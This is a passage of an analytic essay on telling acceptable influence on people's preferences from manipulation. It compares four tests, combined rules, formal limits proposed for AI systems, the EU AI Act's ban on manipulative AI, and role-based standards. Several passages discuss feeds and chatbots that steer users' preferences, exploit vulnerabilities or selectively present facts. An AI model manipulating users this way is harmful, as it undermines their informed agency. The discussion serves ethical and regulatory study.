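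This suggests adding a variable for whether the person's beliefs are accurate. Carroll and colleagues mention judging everything by the ratings someone would give if her beliefs were correct. Bob the conspiracy theorist presumably welcomes the videos because he thinks they are true. If he knew they were false, he might rate them −100 and inaction 10, as he did at the start, and both of his selves would prefer inaction. Tired Diana may expect a workout to leave her exhausted. If she knew how she would feel afterwards, she might rate the nudge 20, and both of her selves would prefer it to inaction. These corrected ratings represent idealized endorsement, while a record of whether the influencer's claims were true would represent the version of the process test that requires accuracy. Neither helps when only someone's values change, as when Connor loses his concern for Marek.

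A second variable, representing the process test, is the route by which the change came about. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) shows how to model one kind of route. A feed can gain from showing Bob a video because he clicks on it, and also because it changes his preferences so that he clicks more later. The method represents these causal paths in a diagram and trains the system only on gains that don't pass through his preferences. The feed then has no incentive to change his preferences, though it may still do so by accident. But the method treats every route through a person's preferences alike, so Diana's app would have no incentive to change hers either. To separate the two cases, a model would have to distinguish between routes such as doing a workout and watching a one-sided supply of videos.

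*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same issue about people whose moral judgments gradually shift while an AI system is learning from them. They may have stopped considering all the information in front of them, which would be a reason to ignore the shift, or they may have been working out what they think, in which case the system should follow their later answers. The shift could look the same either way, so developers need to know what caused it.

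The disclosure test would need another variable to represent what the person knows about the influence. Diana presumably knows that a training app is designed to get her to exercise, while Bob may not know why a particular video appeared.

Meta-preferences, which belong to the endorsement test, are harder to add. In a DR-MDP, people rate what the system does but can't directly rate a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a limitation and suggest allowing such ratings. Diana might then say, when she installs the app, that she wants it to push her even when she objects, much as Marta disliked her homework but wanted to recover. Bob, however, has said he doesn't want to be pushed toward conspiracy theories.

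In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest why a single rating can hide this difference. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and values. Diana's −100 may express only a short-term want that conflicts with her goals, while Bob's may express his values. They also propose treating meta-preferences as explicit constraints on a system, for example by limiting how far it may move someone from where a baseline policy would have left her.

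But meta-preferences can change too, as Connor's may have. If Bob's did, a designer would have to decide whether to follow his old ones or his new ones.

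## Combining the four tests into one rule

A record of someone's preferences can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but the four tests also use facts about how a change came about and what the person knew. Each test misclassifies some cases when used alone, so a rule that combines them might use one test to correct another's mistakes.

The table below covers the six kinds of change and their main variants. It uses one version of each test to get definite answers. A change passes if the person would have changed this way without the influencer, if she approved of the change beforehand, if it came about through her own reasoning while she could stop it, and if the influencer declared his aim. A dagger (†) marks an answer that could be different under another version of the same test. The last column is a guess at what most people would say.

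| Case | Natural trajectory | Endorsement | Process | Disclosure | Common judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nell, taught to share | No baseline | No answer † | Fail † | Fail † | Acceptable |
| Omar, argued out of eating meat | Fail | Fail † | Pass | Pass | Acceptable |
| Ruth, punished for asking questions | No baseline | No answer † | Fail | Unclear | Manipulation |
| Marta, less ambitious after therapy | Fail | Fail † | Pass | Pass | Acceptable |
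| Starving patient pressed into hospital | Fail | Fail † | Fail † | Pass | Acceptable if her life is in danger |
| Sam, counselled to lose his attractions | Pass, if it changes nothing | Pass † | Pass | Pass † | Unacceptable, though disputed |
| Leila, conditioned asleep at her request | Fail | Pass | Fail † | Pass † | Acceptable |
| Hugo, conditioned secretly | Fail | Fail † | Fail | Fail | Manipulation |
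| Connor, recruited by the League | Fail | Fail † | Pass † | Pass † | Objectionable |
| Clarkson, converted by reading | Fail | Fail † | Pass | Pass | Acceptable |
| Priya, openly invited to a church | Fail | Fail † | Pass | Pass | Acceptable |
| Ben, recruited under a false description | Fail | Fail † | Fail † | Fail | Manipulation |
| Joan, attached to her streak | Fail | Fail † | Fail † | Pass | Disputed |
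| Colin, absorbed by a video feed | Fail | Fail † | Fail † | Pass † | Disputed |

Thirteen of the fourteen answers about endorsement have a dagger, mostly because the person approved afterwards but not beforehand. The starving patient fails the process test because other people pressed her into treatment, but she passes the version based on the capacity to revise, since feeding her restores her judgment. Connor and Clarkson get the same four answers, and only the daggers distinguish them.

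### Four ways to combine them

The most cautious rule would require a change to pass every test. In the table, only Sam's counselling does, and it passes the natural-trajectory test only because it probably won't work. The rule therefore permits help only when it is unlikely to work. Dropping the natural-trajectory test doesn't fix the rule, because Omar, Marta, Clarkson and Priya had not approved of their changes beforehand. If not objecting beforehand counted as approval, all four would pass, but so would Connor.

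If passing any one test is enough, the rule has the opposite fault and permits too much. The League would pass by printing its aims on a leaflet, and Elsa's cult could pass by announcing its drugs. If approval afterwards counts, Hugo's wife and Ben's recruiters might also pass. Yet Nell's parents would still fail, because they pass none of the tests in the versions used here.

Both rules do badly because each accumulates one kind of error from all four tests. Suppose the tests err independently and each wrongly rejects one acceptable change in ten. A rule that requires a change to pass all four then rejects $1-0.9^4$, or about 34 percent, of acceptable changes. If each test wrongly clears one manipulation in ten, a rule that requires passing only one clears about 34 percent of manipulations. The tests aren't really independent, but adding more of them still makes the strict rule stricter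 and the lenient rule more lenient.

One could instead rank the tests, and consult a lower one only when those above it give no answer. If prior endorsement ranks first, the rule misjudges Nell, Omar, Marta, Clarkson, Priya, Sam and the starving patient. If process ranks first, it misjudges Nell, Leila, Connor, Sam and the patient. Ranking disclosure first works best, misjudging only Nell, Connor and Sam, but that is partly luck, since few of the manipulators in the table act openly. It would also clear the air force officers who preached to the airmen under their command. The lower tests seldom matter, because the first test nearly always gives an answer, even when that answer is wrong.

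A default with exceptions works better. The process test is the best default, because it clears Omar, Marta, Clarkson and Priya for reasons that seem right. The other tests then supply exceptions:

- Permission can excuse an influence that bypasses reason, if the person agreed to a specific change by a specific method and can withdraw. This clears Leila.
- Concealment cancels a pass if the influence would have failed had the person known about it. This catches the League's filter, as well as Ben's recruiters if they claim that he reasoned his way to the faith.
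- Other people may overrule a refusal if there is evidence, apart from the refusal, that the person's judgment is impaired. This covers the starving patient.
- With a young child, the process test applies to the whole upbringing and asks whether it builds the capacity to revise. This separates Nell from Ruth.

The natural-trajectory test settles nothing under this rule. A large departure from the baseline is only a reason to look more closely.

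The exceptions were chosen with the table's cases in view, so we should expect the rule to fit them. Other cases test it more fairly. The rule allows the silent retreat, whose guest agreed in advance to give up her car keys. But it forbids the forest lesson that Emile's tutor gave, which depended on hiding that they weren't lost, and many people would find that too harsh. It also still allows what Sam's counsellor did, because neither the default nor any exception depends on whether a treatment works or does harm. And it would allow the League to give Connor only true and representative facts, even if he then stopped caring about Marek.

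### Limits instead of passes and fails

Kanwal and Tran propose a combined rule for AI systems that replaces pass-or-fail tests with limits. The system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being, but may use only policies that stay within every limit. This allows small changes, which avoids the worst result of requiring policies to pass every test.

Write $\tau$ for the whole course of the interaction, from time 0 to time $T$, and $\theta_t$ for the person's preferences at time $t$. One limit applies to conflict within the person, such as a craving that works against her values:

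$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

$D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values recommend different actions, given her circumstances and beliefs $s_t$. The factor $\gamma$ can give less weight to conflict in the distant future, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. Another limit applies to later regret:

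$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

This measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end. For the size and speed of influence, they compare the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all }t.$$

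Here $d$ is the distance between her expected preferences under the two policies, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step. Finally, the system must not be expected to increase factual error in any belief $b$ that shapes her preferences:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big]\le\mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

They add a fifth requirement but give no formula for it. The less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour keeping her options open, including her ability to develop new beliefs and preferences.

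The limit on factual error is the most useful addition. The League's group chat exceeds it even though every post is true, because the selection of posts leaves Connor with a worse estimate of who commits burglaries. The limit on regret is weaker because it relies on the preferences the person ends up with, so Connor's and Elsa's cases would both stay within it.

In the limits on influence, Kanwal and Tran mean $\delta_{\max}$ to restrict the speed of change, but $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the person and her baseline, not the amount she moved since the last step. Suppose Finley's liking for jazz would have stayed at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cap is 0.3. A feed may then raise it to 0.5 over a year or overnight. To limit speed, a designer would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

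The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If Finley stays at 0.5 for 52 weeks, the weekly gaps of 0.3 add up to 15.6. A feed that pushed Finley to 0.9 for two weeks and then let the enthusiasm fade would use only 1.4 of the budget, although many people would find it more troubling. The cap would stop that feed, but only because it limits the size of a change.

None of the limits requires the person's permission or even their knowledge. Software that gently conditioned Hugo in his sleep might stay within all of them if he ended up grateful.

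Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline, though suited to limiting manipulation, is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases, intervention may be necessary to preserve a person's agency. Leila's case is an example, since without intervention she would smoke more. They let the baseline vary with context, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which preferences are harmful before applying the limit. They also leave others to choose the distances and thresholds, and say that each choice involves a moral commitment. A designer who approves of an influence could therefore permit it by raising $B$.

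### Weighing without a formula

Blumenthal-Barby thinks bioethicists rely too heavily on labels such as "manipulation" and "coercion", and should judge each influence by its effect on autonomy and by the relationship between the two people. Without using thresholds, she considers what the person knows, would accept and can reasonably expect, and also whether the influence would damage the relationship by implying a lack of respect.

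She imagines two doctors who show a patient the same vivid video of what could happen without surgery. One humbly believes that the video will help the patient appreciate the consequences. The other thinks the patient is too stupid to follow an explanation and too emotional to resist a fright. If the patient senses these attitudes, only the second doctor damages the relationship. A rule based on the technique alone would treat the two doctors alike.

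Her approach also handles Sam's case better than the four tests do. Sam knows what his counsellor is doing and approves of it, but a counsellor owes her client more than openness, and she fails in that duty by offering a treatment she has little reason to think will work.

However, she gives no method for weighing her questions when they conflict. She accepts that a doctor might be justified in steering a patient in a way the patient would reject if he knew about it. In her example, a competent patient is reluctant to take a psychiatric drug, and without it he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions. The doctor mentions the risks between descriptions of the benefits. Someone who cares more about the patient's present choice than about his future abilities could answer all her questions the same way she does and still condemn the doctor.

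The answers can also depend on how someone describes the influence. Suppose a surgeon quotes survival rates instead of death rates. Blumenthal-Barby notes that a patient may object if she hears that the surgeon did this to make her more likely to consent, but may accept it if she hears that he wanted to avoid frightening her and thought surgery suited her values. Both descriptions can be true, so if the test is whether someone would approve of an influence, the influencer can choose the more flattering description.

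### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act combines several tests into a rule with legal force. The ban has applied since February 2025, and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which appeared in 2025 and are not binding, explain that selling or using an AI system is prohibited only if all of these conditions hold:

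- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The condition about techniques covers much of the process and disclosure tests, and the phrase about a decision people would not otherwise have taken brings in a baseline. Harm is a new element. A ban applies only if every condition is met, so the law works much like the rule that passing any one test is enough. That is a poor rule for deciding what counts as manipulation, but it is easier to defend when the fines are heavy, and the guidelines say officials should read the bans narrowly for that reason. Other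 laws, such as consumer protection law, still apply to whatever the ban leaves out.

The law avoids the familiar mistakes of requiring intent and treating openness as a complete defence. It can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, a passage explaining the law's purpose, also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

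Several of the Commission's examples resemble the cases in the table. In one, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely consent. Leila's conditioning would pass for the same reason. But the guidelines also allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to steer users away from smoking, on the ground that the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. This example doesn't mention consent, so an automated version of what Hugo's wife did might escape the ban, however much he objected.

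A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them toward extremist views, including violence. If the League had recruited Connor with a chatbot, his unemployment might have counted as a vulnerability under this ban, but his loneliness and grievance would not have, since anyone can have them. Officials would still have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, and the loss of his concern for Marek probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

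The recital also says that the bans should not affect medical treatment, such as psychotherapy, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, including explicit consent by the patient or a legal representative. Sam's parents might consent. But the requirement to follow medical standards would count against a chatbot that offered conversion therapy, an objection the four tests couldn't supply.

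Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticized an earlier draft of the Act for covering behaviour but neglecting preferences. Behaviour and preferences affect each other, and a system could change what someone wants now and cause harmful behaviour only much later. They proposed banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate preferences. They also worried about the draft's exemption for approved therapeutic purposes, because a company might write such a purpose into its terms of service, and Europe regulates digital therapies poorly.

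Their objection about preferences also applies to the final text, which still refers to behaviour and decisions. The gap is somewhat narrower now because the Commission's guidelines mention effects on how people form values and opinions, and the recital includes harms that build up over time. But a feed that made a million people slightly more contemptuous of their neighbours would be hard to prosecute if nobody could connect it to a harmful decision.

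Adding preferences to the ban would create a different problem. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a liking or disliking. By that definition, nearly every advertisement and song recommendation tries to change preferences. The ban's scope would then depend on how the law defined "manipulate", and that definition could not require a harmful decision. A regulator can investigate a purchase or an injury, but would have more trouble proving that someone's new liking for jazz came about in the wrong way.

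### Standards for each role

Perhaps no single rule covers parents, therapists, preachers and vendors because they owe people different things. Blumenthal-Barby describes a shopkeeper who arranges a display to draw attention to expensive goods, and a wife who buys her tool-loving husband a new mower so that he will cut the grass. She expects few people to object to either, but more to object to a physician who quotes relative risks to steer a patient toward a preventive drug, or a government that pumps the smell of fruit through public transport to get people to eat better. None of the four persuades by argument, so something else must make the difference. She explains it partly by the fact that we expect this sort of influence from shops and spouses, but not from doctors or governments.

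Someone could go further than she does and replace the general rule with separate standards for each role. Parents could train habits before a child understands the reasons, provided that the child can question them later. Therapists would need the patient's consent and evidence that the treatment works. Preachers could try to change a stranger's deepest commitments, as long as they didn't lie about who they were. Vendors could appeal to vanity but not invent facts about the product. These standards deal with most of the cases in the table, including Sam's, without deciding what manipulation is.

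They also explain why the same words can be acceptable from one person and not from another. Anna may tell Priya that faith would give her life a meaning it lacks, but Marta's therapist should not say this to Marta, who came to him for help with depression.

One difficulty is that a role can have bad standards. Ruth's teachers do exactly what their school expects of them, and for most of history husbands had wide authority over their wives' opinions. To criticize these roles, we need a standard from outside them, such as whether people can still question what they have learned and leave. A defender of role-based standards could accept a few such minimum requirements, but they would amount to a modest general rule.

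AI systems raise a more serious difficulty because one system can fill several roles at once. The same chatbot might teach a girl spelling, comfort her father, discuss God with him and recommend a mattress. In January 2026 OpenAI decided to introduce advertising on ChatGPT, which many people also use for emotional support. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' intellectual disabilities to get them to buy expensive medical products. The same influence might be ordinary salesmanship in a shop, but these users came to the chatbot for treatment.

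People also hold several roles at once. The officers who preached to airmen could not set aside their rank when they talked about God. Institutions have ways of handling such conflicts, such as requiring a doctor who owns shares in a clinic to disclose them. One solution for AI systems would be to keep the roles apart, for example by barring advertisements from any conversation about a user's mental health. Another would be to hold the system to the strictest standard that applies to any of its roles.

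Both solutions help more when a vendor's interests interfere with therapy than when roles have incompatible standards. A tutor should correct a pupil's mistakes whether or not she asks, while a counsellor helping someone decide whether to have a child should avoid favouring either answer. Neither standard is a stricter form of the other. Conversations also drift from one role to another without anyone saying so. A man who has talked to a chatbot about his depression for months may ask it one night whether he should leave his church. A therapist would probably help him think it through without taking sides, his pastor would urge him to stay, and a friend might just say what he thought. The man hasn't said which role he wants the chatbot to take, and he may not know.
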